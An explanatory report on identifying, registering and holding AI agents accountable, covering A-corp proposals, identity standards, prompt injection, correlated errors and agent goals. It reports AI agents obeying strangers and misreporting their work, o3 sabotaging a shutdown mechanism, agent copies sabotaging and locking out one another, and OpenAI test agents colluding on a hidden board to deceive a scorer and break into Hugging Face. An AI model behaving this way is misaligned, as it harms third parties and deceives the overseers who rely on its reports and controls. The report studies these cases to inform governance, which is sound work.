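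3. The AI with the private key will therefore give broad powers only to AIs that it is confident share its goals.
4. It will sometimes be wrong. If two AIs with different goals both gain full control, each has a reason to spend the money before the other does, and the corporation runs out.
5. The corporations that survive will be those that pursue a coherent set of goals.

Suppose one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first copy has the key, it might let the second compare taxi fares to the airport, but it won't let the second buy plane tickets until it has better evidence of the second's goal. People outside the corporation don't have to work out whether the two copies are one agent or two.

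### Would the incentives work?

One of the three objections that *How to Count AIs* answers is that the proposal treats AIs too much like people. The reply is reasonable: the proposal relies only on how AIs behave. Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it has enough power to stop, and that a corporation would help it accumulate that power. The reply is that courts could see and confiscate the assets, that a lawful way to become rich makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would help defend a system they profit from. But an AI waiting for its chance would also have a clean record, and the registry would show its assets but not its plans.

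The third objection is that A-corps could control much of the economy and leave humans with little influence. Arbel and his co-authors reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that humans would still have the vote. Their reply assumes that humans would keep enough political power to use these remedies, but part of the objection is that they might not.

These objections mostly concern whether A-corps are desirable, but there are also reasons to doubt that they would sort AIs into coherent agents. The third step requires one AI to judge another's goals, which is the same problem that human observers can't solve. Arbel and his co-authors accept that AIs will make mistakes here and rely on failing corporations to close. But competition selects for solvency, which doesn't require one set of goals. Ordinary companies survive for decades with departments that work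 against each other. A surviving A-corp would have avoided ruinous conflict, but it might still contain several agents in the thick sense.

The sanction also has to come while the agent still has something to lose. The Qwen agents finished their work and disappeared months before the FBI arrived. Seizing a corporation's money can't stop an agent from achieving a goal it has already achieved, though it may deter a manager that plans to keep using the corporation.

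Another gap is that some acts need no signature. A bank can refuse a payment order without a valid token, but the routers in the story required only a password, so an AI could have committed the offence without identifying itself. Arbel and his co-authors recognise that voluntary registration would not be enough, partly because the victim of an accident has no chance to check credentials. They would eventually require AI agents that act in public to register, and businesses to check that they have. This would make it harder for an unregistered agent to open a bank account or rent computing power. But the defence contractor would still have to trace the intrusion from its network to a particular machine before the registry became useful.

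The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that governments should ban businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. He also suggested that these businesses might move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and his co-authors answer that a country can impose its rules at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to American markets and computing power.

Argentina is an early test of how much of the proposal a legislature would adopt. On 29 May 2026, its government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies" run by AI agents. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a follow-up by the same three scholars, such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its assets for harm its agents cause. But the bill has no registry of keys and does not require disclosure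 of who ultimately owns the company, so a victim might be unable to find out which company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. The scholars reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway and that registration would make them easier to control. This argument supports their own proposal more than Argentina's bill, which omits the registration. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that the governing party revived the bill in a Senate committee in August.

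### What existing records identify

Arbel and his co-authors consider the technology for A-corps mature, because similar keys and tokens already protect email accounts and bank transfers. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung are less optimistic in *AI Identity* (2026), which divides the identity of AI systems into four layers, each with its own kind of record.

| Layer | What it identifies | Typical record | How long it lasts |
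|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights, their architecture and origin | A model card (a published description) or a digital fingerprint of the weights | Until someone retrains the model |
| Agent | A deployment with particular instructions, persona and tools | An Agent Card or a fingerprint of the instructions | A session or task |
| Workload | One running process | A certificate for that process | Briefly; each new process needs its own |
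| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has permitted | An access token | As long as the permission lasts |

In the wifi story, the model record would group the eighteen Claudes together, while the workload record would separate them. No layer records goals, so none supplies the thick count. The records also vary in how much they prove. A model card describes a model but doesn't prove that a particular program runs on it, and a provider writes its own Agent Card. The name "build 3847.20b" was even weaker evidence, because the agent had only announced it.

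Workload records are the most reliable. Under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, a service on the same machine checks a program before giving it a certificate. The service may check which user account the program runs under and whether its software matches the registered version. Another program on that machine therefore can't get the certificate for Ana's agent just by asking. Block, a payments company, uses SPIFFE in production with related standards. The certificate proves which process is communicating, but not what the process will do next.

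When a person delegates authority to an agent, a token can name both. If Ana's agent books a room, the token would identify Ana and the agent acting for her. This works well for a single step, but Ana's agent might instead ask a travel company's agent to arrange a trip, and that agent might ask a hotel's agent for a room. Each step should pass on no more authority than the last. However, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let the hotel trace the permission back to Ana. The hotel's software might also be unable to compare "book travel" with "reserve rooms", because services have no common vocabulary for permissions.

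The disagreement about maturity is therefore partly about scope. A single A-corp could issue and check its own tokens with current technology. The wifi story involves several companies, and the standards are weakest for interactions between companies.

Many organisations have the technology to tell their agents apart but don't use it. Otsuka and his co-authors cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% have them use shared keys. If Ana's and Ben's agents use the same key, the firm's records will show that one of its agents deleted a file but not which one.

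### IDs and registries

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, is an early proposal for identifying AI systems. Arbel and colleagues think it could solve the problem of thin identity but not that of thick identity. Official work since then has also emphasized tracing acts and permissions.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity of AI agents. It covers authentication, limits on what agents may do, ways to ensure that nobody can later deny an action, protection against malicious instructions, and governance. It doesn't include instructions for building any of this. That month the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, started an initiative to develop standards that would let different companies' agents work together.

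A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, is more specific. It combines certificates for running programs with credentials that link each agent to a human or organisational owner. In April 2026, the draft's security section was still only a placeholder. Singapore's cyber security agency went further on registries in its October 2025 guidance, which calls on organisations to keep a register of trusted agents, check their credentials and forbid agents from passing privileges to one another without explicit authorisation.

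A registry also has to decide when a changed agent needs a new entry. One proposal puts a fingerprint of the model's weights and its software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change makes the identity invalid. This prevents anyone from secretly replacing the model, but Ana's agent would lose its identity, and any reputation attached to it, at every update. An A-corp, by contrast, keeps its identity even if all the AIs inside it change. The first method suits a customer who wants the exact system that an inspector approved, while the second suits a creditor, who needs the debtor to remain the same entity.

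### Which individual acted?

Philosophers disagree about which part of a language-model system, if any, could be an individual with a mind. This matters for responsibility because people usually hold individuals to account only for their own acts. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defends the view that the individual is a virtual instance, meaning one model running in one conversation, on whatever hardware. David Chalmers prefers the whole conversation thread, even if the model changes. Suppose a conversation starts on one model and moves to a second, which then commits a fraud. Chalmers's view implies that one individual took part throughout, while the virtual-instance view implies that the individual from the first half is innocent. Jonathan Birch rejects both candidates because he thinks too little connects one processing step to the next, which would leave no lasting individual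 to blame. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models carry forward far more internal information than the transcript contains.

They also take seriously two views based on personas, the characters that a model adopts. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can produce a malicious persona that appears in unrelated conversations. If the individual is a persona within one conversation, a prompt that changes the persona might replace one individual with another halfway through. If the individual is a persona of the model as a whole, it might be acting in thousands of conversations at once, and punishing a single instance would miss most of it. Under all of these views, the same company deployed the model and the same people gave it permission, so the dispute affects thick identity but not thin identity.

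### What each purpose requires

Most practical purposes don't require thick identity. A hotel that takes a booking from an agent needs to know whom to bill. A regulator that licenses medical agents needs to know which firm is responsible for each one. Good records can meet these needs, and help engineers stop a program or repair a model, without anyone having to decide how many minds or sets of goals are involved.

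Thick identity is needed to influence an AI through promises or penalties about what will happen to it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this commitment can reassure an agent only if what the agent is trying to preserve is in the weights and not, for example, in the memory of one conversation.

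Arbel and his co-authors offer no way to measure thick identity, and they warn that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when their prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and his co-authors infer that some models may care about their copies. But the prompt also made the shutdown sound permanent, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having copies.

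A more direct test would give two copies separate tasks and let the first gain ten minutes of computing time for its own task by taking twenty from the second. If it cared equally about both tasks, it would refuse. The experimenter would then replace the second copy with an unrelated agent. If the first copy still refused, it might just be considerate towards everyone, but if it took time from the unrelated agent and not from its copy, that would be evidence of a shared goal. To test deterrence, the experimenter could give the first copy a chance to break a rule and vary whether the penalty falls on it, on the other copy or on an unrelated agent. If the first two penalties deterred it equally and the third did not deter it, a court would have some reason to treat the copies as one unit.

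A model might recognise such a test and behave differently in ordinary use. The result would also apply only to the instructions tested, since two copies that cooperate on one trip may compete when one is sent to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. A registry could record an agent's owner and update the entry only when ownership changes, but it would have to measure thick identity again whenever the model or its instructions changed.

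## Do the boundaries between AI agents hold?

Even if a firm can tell Ana's agent from Ben's, an outsider may be able to steer one of them, or both may make the same mistake. Under Jennings's definition, others can influence an encapsulated agent only through its interface, which addresses steering. The definition doesn't imply that separate agents make mistakes independently, but anyone who has one agent check another's work also relies on that independence.

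### Instructions and data in one stream

An ordinary program keeps its commands apart from the data it works on. If Ana's calendar were an object, its add-meeting method would store a meeting's title as text, whatever words it contained. A language-model agent has no such separation. Its scaffold puts Ana's instructions, Ben's messages, incoming emails and tool results into one context, and the model predicts the text that comes next. The model may follow a sentence in a stranger's email as an order rather than treat it as information. Planting instructions where an agent will read them is called prompt injection.

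Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by sending commands and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this remedy doesn't work for language models. Developers can mark some text as data or train a model to put its instructions first, but they are adding the distinction to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the post's warning that it may never be possible to prevent such attacks fully. The centre recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that someone else can trick into using its authority on their behalf.

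In the mathematical model of a multi-agent system, a hostile email is one more observation, so the formula for encapsulation still holds after Ana has lost control of her agent. A2A's rule that agents keep their internals hidden doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what others can see, and the attack comes through what the agent reads.

### Six agents and twenty testers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, email and an account on the chat platform Discord. The agents could run commands on their machines and edit their own instruction files. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

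The testers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail. Many involved agents obeying strangers. Agents did most of what non-owners asked as long as it didn't look harmful, and one gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when the tester asked for the whole message.

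Agents also misjudged who was talking to them. When a tester changed his display name to the owner's, an agent noticed that his permanent user ID didn't match. But the same trick worked in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt, and the agent deleted its memory and configuration files at his request. Some agents also misreported their own work. One erased its local email set-up to protect a secret and announced that the secret was gone, although the message containing it was still in the mailbox.

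Other failures needed more than one agent. A tester told two agents to answer each other, and they kept talking for at least nine days. A tester also persuaded an agent to adopt rules in an online document that the tester could edit. The tester later added harmful rules, which the agent obeyed. The agent also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

In most of these cases, the testers made requests through the ordinary interface and didn't have to break through a boundary. An agent's files stayed private only as long as the agent correctly judged who was asking and why.

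Shapira and colleagues trace the failures to three capacities that the agents lacked:

- A stakeholder model would represent whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect, and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful.
- A self-model would let an agent recognise the limits of its competence and resources, and hand over to its owner in time. One agent answered a small monitoring request by starting two background programs that would never stop, and then reported success.
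- A private deliberation surface would let an agent work something out where others cannot see it. One agent promised to reply "silently via email only" and posted the reply in a public channel. Hiding the model's reasoning would not have prevented this, because the agent had lost track of who could read what.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The testers were looking for weaknesses, the agents had very few restrictions, and newer models have since appeared. Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 versions of a message with fake marks of authority, and another refused to alter stored emails, though it was technically able to. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to remove some of the failures, but they consider the mixing of instructions and data a fundamental problem that more capable agents could make more dangerous.

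### Boundaries enforced by software

Engineers can rely less on the model's judgment by having other software enforce the boundary. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach and identifies five boundaries. The table shows how they apply to Ana's agent.

| Boundary | Example of a failure | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
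| User and agent | A colleague's request becomes a standing rule | Carry trusted instructions in a separate or signed form |
| Agent and tool | Text from the room-booking tool redirects the agent | Give each tool a fixed format and narrow permissions |
| Agent and execution | The agent deletes a diary as soon as the model proposes it | Check high-impact actions first and make them reversible |
| Agent and agent | Ana's agent takes a message from Ben's agent as a command | Keep memories separate and monitor how messages spread |
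| System and environment | A hotel's web page changes what the agent books | Record where each piece of text came from and quarantine suspect text |

Text can cross any of these boundaries safely. Jing and colleagues define isolation as failing only when something gains more trust, authority, capability or lasting influence than the interface allows. They classify a failure by the first boundary it violates and treat later violations as its spread. In *Agents of Chaos*, the failure involving the editable rulebook began at the boundary between user and agent, when a non-owner's proposal became a standing rule. The tester's later edits reached the agent through the environment, and the failure spread to a second agent when the first one shared the link.

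Shapira and colleagues suggest guarding against a false display name by writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. This would help, but the model would still have to make the check. If the scaffold's software compared the IDs instead and blocked privileged requests from anyone but the owner, a persuasive message would make no difference. This would move part of encapsulation out of the agent and into its surroundings, much as Weyns and colleagues recommended for other rules.

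Such checks do less to prevent misuse of permissions the agent needs for its job. Ana's agent has to read emails from strangers and answer them, so a stranger may still talk it into revealing when her house will be empty. Her firm could forbid it to answer strangers, but then it couldn't arrange meetings with new clients. Jennings described the same trade-off when he warned that making agents predictable limits what they can do.

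Jing and colleagues found less systematic research on isolation between agents than on attacks through users or web pages. They also note that a defence can fail once information changes form. If Ana's agent summarises a web page for Ben's agent, the summary may no longer indicate that its contents came from a stranger. Their survey covers the available designs well, but it doesn't measure how much protection each gives in use.

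### Separate agents, similar choices

Perfect isolation would not make agents independent. Two copies of a model that never communicate can still make the same mistake, because they share the weights that produced it.

Anthropic repeatedly saw agents make the same choices in its August 2026 experiments. In an early version of the game-building test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random would therefore have matched at least 35% of the time (153 of 435 possible pairs). When Anthropic asked a swarm for something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program, although they could have consulted one another.

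Conformity caused worse problems than duplicate names in other experiments. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does worse if all defect. The agents could communicate, yet they settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

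These are single experiments with Claude models, and most have no human comparison. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared people with 16 language models. They asked both groups open questions, such as to name a city, and sometimes rewarded pairs for giving the same answer or for giving different ones.

| | Two people agree | Two copies of one model agree |
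|---|---|---|
| Reward for the same answer | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for different answers | 3.5% | 27% |

Similarity therefore helps agents when they need to match. Without talking, Ana's and Ben's agents would probably settle on the same café more easily than two strangers would, but they would find it harder to avoid choosing the same meeting room. When differing was rewarded, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, but copies of one model still matched far more often than people did.

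### The effective number of agents

Suppose five agents review a piece of code, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. If the five always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the firm has paid for four reviewers who add nothing.

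Real agents are somewhere in between. Let *r* be the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always err together. Let *v* be the variance of one agent's errors. The share of *n* agents that are wrong on a given case then has variance

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For *m* independent agents, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

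*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 agents and *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about two. A million agents would also count as about two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the factor in the formula to research on voting by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992.

The effective number measures how much independent evidence a group provides, not how often its majority is right. For example, if five reviewers share a single judgment on half of all cases and judge independently on the rest, *r* is 0.5 and their majority is wrong 5.4% of the time (half of 10% plus half of 0.86%). With 100 reviewers the error rate is 5.0%, and adding more cannot lower it further. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that the majority's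 error rate also has a floor above zero in a more general model of shared errors, however large the committee.

### How correlated the errors are

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured *r* for models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The table compares other groups on the same 400 pairs of answers. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones, here three Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

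| Judges | *r* | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 6 frontier | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies provided little more independent evidence than one. But they had the most accurate majority, so a firm shouldn't choose reviewers for their independence alone. Part of their correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because judges who correctly reject a wrong key are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key hardly changed *r* for the ten open-weight judges. The frontier judges made far fewer errors, so a few mistakes in the key could affect their *r* more.

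Other tests also found shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Agents that talk to each other may become even more alike. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had panels of agents score code, job applicants and scientific papers over five rounds, with each agent seeing the others' comments between rounds. In most settings, the variance of their scores fell by half or more. This could be harmless, since reviewers who learn from one another should also converge. The hiring panels are more concerning. Ganesh and colleagues told one agent to favour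 ethnic stereotypes for two rounds and then withdrew the instruction, but the bias had already spread to the other agents and it remained. An outsider who gains control of one agent can therefore lead a whole panel into the same error, using only the messages its members are supposed to exchange.

### What could make agents more independent

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. Some evidence supports both reasons. In Ballestero and colleagues' games, pairs of different models agreed less than copies of one model, and so did models with different personas. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers if they have the same developer or architecture, or are similar in size.

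Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they sampled one model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single vote. Open-weight models from different families had correlations of about 0.6. These are correlations between hidden scores that Li and Hai assume lie behind each yes-or-no vote, so they can't be used as *r* in the formula above. They still show that adding a model from a second family helps much more than sampling the same model again.

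Buying from a second company may not be enough. Among Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Ganesh and colleagues also found that mixed-model panels kept the same blind spots and still spread the planted bias.

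Different contexts could help more, but researchers have measured their effect much less, since a benchmark normally gives every model the same question and information. *Agents of Chaos* describes one suggestive case, in which two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 received the same request from a non-owner to move a file. One refused and the other complied. The agent that refused later warned the other, which then adopted the stricter policy. Different tools should also help, because an agent that runs a program can catch errors that an agent only reading the code will miss.

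Human organisations conform as well. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Across a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so about 115 times. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

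Voting still helped: a single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority of three failed 131 times. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because their members shared the geometrical mistake. The experiment shows that people make correlated errors too, though Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that copies of a model are considerably more alike than people are.

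### Measuring the independence of deployed agents

Nearly all these figures come from benchmarks and staged experiments. To find out how independent its own agents are, a firm could take real cases whose answers it already knows and mix them into the agents' normal work. The agents would keep their usual memories, tools and instructions. The firm would record which agents erred on each case and calculate *r*, then vary one thing at a time:

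- copies of one model with the same context and with separate contexts
- agents on different models with the same context
- the same agents before and after they exchange messages
- human employees who handle the same cases.

A high *r* could still arise either because agents share a flaw or because some cases are hard for all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to tell these apart. It takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong, measures how often both give the same wrong answer, and compares this with how prone other models are to giving that answer. The cause determines whether the system needs a reviewer that doesn't share the flaw or one that is better at hard cases.

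For the many jobs that have no answer key, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a team's effective size from the spread of its answers, so that four equally common answers count as four agents. This takes little computation, but a team whose members all agree counts as one agent whether they are right or wrong.

The firm should also include some harmless attempts at manipulation, because an average over routine cases could hide rare failures that affect every agent at once. It could send each misleading message to a hundred agents that share a model but have different owners and memories, and count how many obey. If about 30 obeyed each message, their different contexts would be protecting some of them. If nearly all obeyed some messages and nearly all refused others, a message that worked on Ana's agent would probably work on Ben's too.

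## Do AI agents pursue the goals they were given?

An agent in Jennings's sense has a design objective and acts to meet it. The canonical view links goals to actions through Newell's principle of rationality, under which an agent selects actions it knows will serve its goals. The principle applies to any goal, whatever its source, so an agent can satisfy it while efficiently pursuing something nobody wanted.

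### Intended, instructed and revealed goals

The "goal" of a language-model agent can mean what its principal wants (the intended goal), what it was literally instructed to do (the instructed goal), or whatever goal best predicts its behaviour (the revealed goal). Suppose Ana wants time to write on Friday afternoons and tells her agent to keep them free of meetings. If the agent turns away the firm's largest client without telling her, it has followed her instruction but not done what she wanted. If it gives up Friday afternoon to anyone who asks three times, it has done neither, and its revealed goal is closer to satisfying whoever is most insistent.

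Instructions nearly always leave out part of what the user intends. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which any reasonable shopper would take to include a size and a budget. A language model also has tendencies from its training, so people mostly have to watch what an agent does to find out where the goal it pursues differs from the one it was given. This works best in situations where the two goals would lead to different actions.

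### Three instructions for one program

Anthropic's August 2026 experiments included such a case, modelled on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three instances of one model each had their own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran a Python program, and each instance had instructions to rewrite it in a different language. The instances started with no information about each other. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours per run.

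With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They locked rivals out of the shared machine, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing ones, and disguised their own software as something harmless or as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, when one agent locked the others out
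- passivity, when all but one agent refused to go on
- truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop
- unsettled, when the conflict was still going on after four hours.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or unsettled, with dozens of runs unresolved |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force and then by truce |
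| Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some runs after a lockout that the agents reversed |

The figure for Mythos 5 measures only how the conflicts ended. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving a conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left notes apologising to one another, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

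The experiment is good evidence that agents act on objectives of their own. The three instances had the same weights and differed mainly in the language they had been told to use, yet each fought for its own language. They were three agents by Kenton and colleagues' test, in which an experimenter changes a goal and checks whether behaviour changes. The result also shows that copies of a model don't automatically care about each other's success, which matters for thick identity.

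Whether the sabotage was a failure or an excess of goal-directedness depends on which goal it is measured against. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla had each given one of the instructions. If Ana's agent locks out the other two, it has pursued its instructed goal exactly as Newell's principle predicts. But Ana presumably wanted both a working program and good relations with her colleagues, so measured against her intention, the agent pursued one part of the goal much too hard. Anthropic suspects that the worst-behaved models failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

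An agent can agree to a truce without caring less about its goal. Suppose the three agents are equally strong, each cares only about its own language, and a fight has a probability *d* of ending without a winner. Fighting then gives each agent a (1 − *d*)/3 chance of success, while a fair contest gives each a 1/3 chance. If *d* is 0.4, the chances are 20% with a fight and 33% with a contest, so even a single-minded agent should prefer the contest.

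In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to compare how well the program performed in each language. The agent responsible for Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, as a single-minded agent would. The other two agents lost and gave up their users' instructions. Their compliance is harder to explain by the instructed goal alone, because a loser that cared only about its own language would have gained by breaking the agreement. It shows that they had some further goal, such as keeping their word or avoiding more damage. Two of the three users would still have found that their agents had negotiated away what they asked for.

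### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Agents can also give up their own task in favour of what other agents are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

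OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got stuck on their tasks and found that they could leave notes for each other on a service that supplied them with software. They used these notes to share discoveries, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, hoping to find information about the test. They obtained credentials and some private data.

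OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

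The intended goal of the test was to measure whether a model could exploit a particular weakness. The instructions told agents to use only that weakness and warned that any other method would fail. The revealed goal was to get a passing score. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag without solving the task. But they believed, based on the published description of the test, that an automated scorer would check how they had got it, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. This search led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the flag alone would have been enough.

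OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four causes of the incident, alongside cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. Some agents stopped working out what would help them pass their own task and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm" or "collective". One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that nobody had authorised this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and ran the code.

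Some other agents read the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. One agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, but another agent vetoed the email. METR found that such objections rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack grew, over 90% took part.

In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed unsanctioned behaviour during one of its own tests. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that in this test, too, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

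### Deference from sub-agent training

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among sub-agents and communicate with them through a collaboration tool. The research model behind most of the intrusion had extra training in persistence and in working with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents without the tool had, in rare cases, improvised ways to communicate during training, and training then reinforced the habit. During one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when models generalised from training with the collaboration tool.

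Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI also thinks sub-agent training was an important reason agents deferred to one another. This is plausible because a sub-agent succeeds in training by carrying out whatever task another agent gives it. If the model learns to do what other agents ask, rather than what its orchestrator asks, it will also follow requests from unfamiliar agents on a message board. METR notes that agents may have taken requests on the board for instructions, but its investigation did not cover the cause in training.

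Nobody has yet published a comparison with a model that lacked sub-agent training, so the effects of that training and of persistence are hard to separate. The agents were also an unusual sample. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and that such an agent may have readily accepted a justification for what it was already doing. It is unclear whether Anthropic's models, which coordinated in the UK test, had similar training. Anderson would find the behaviour less worrying if sub-agent training explains most of it than if models learn collusion as a generally useful strategy.

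Training may also have rewarded sacrifice for the group. A commenter on *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post about agents that gave up their own scores, notes that if a whole team gets the same reward, training could favour members who help the team at their own expense. The commenter doubts that companies train models this way, since they typically reward each model for its own answer.

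OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. An agent that never accepts a goal from a peer is harder to recruit into an attack, but it may also be more willing to fight other agents over something like the choice of programming language. Anderson describes how Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, after which Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training, along with some business-specific training, out of Opus 4.8.

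### Whose goal was it?

The simplest explanation of the intrusion is that each agent pursued its own score and cooperated because cooperation helped. METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
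| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but they suggest that most agents expected some benefit for their own task. An agent seeking information about the scorer may, however, be seeking it for everybody. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying the agents reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. This reasoning is consistent with both self-interest and concern for the group.

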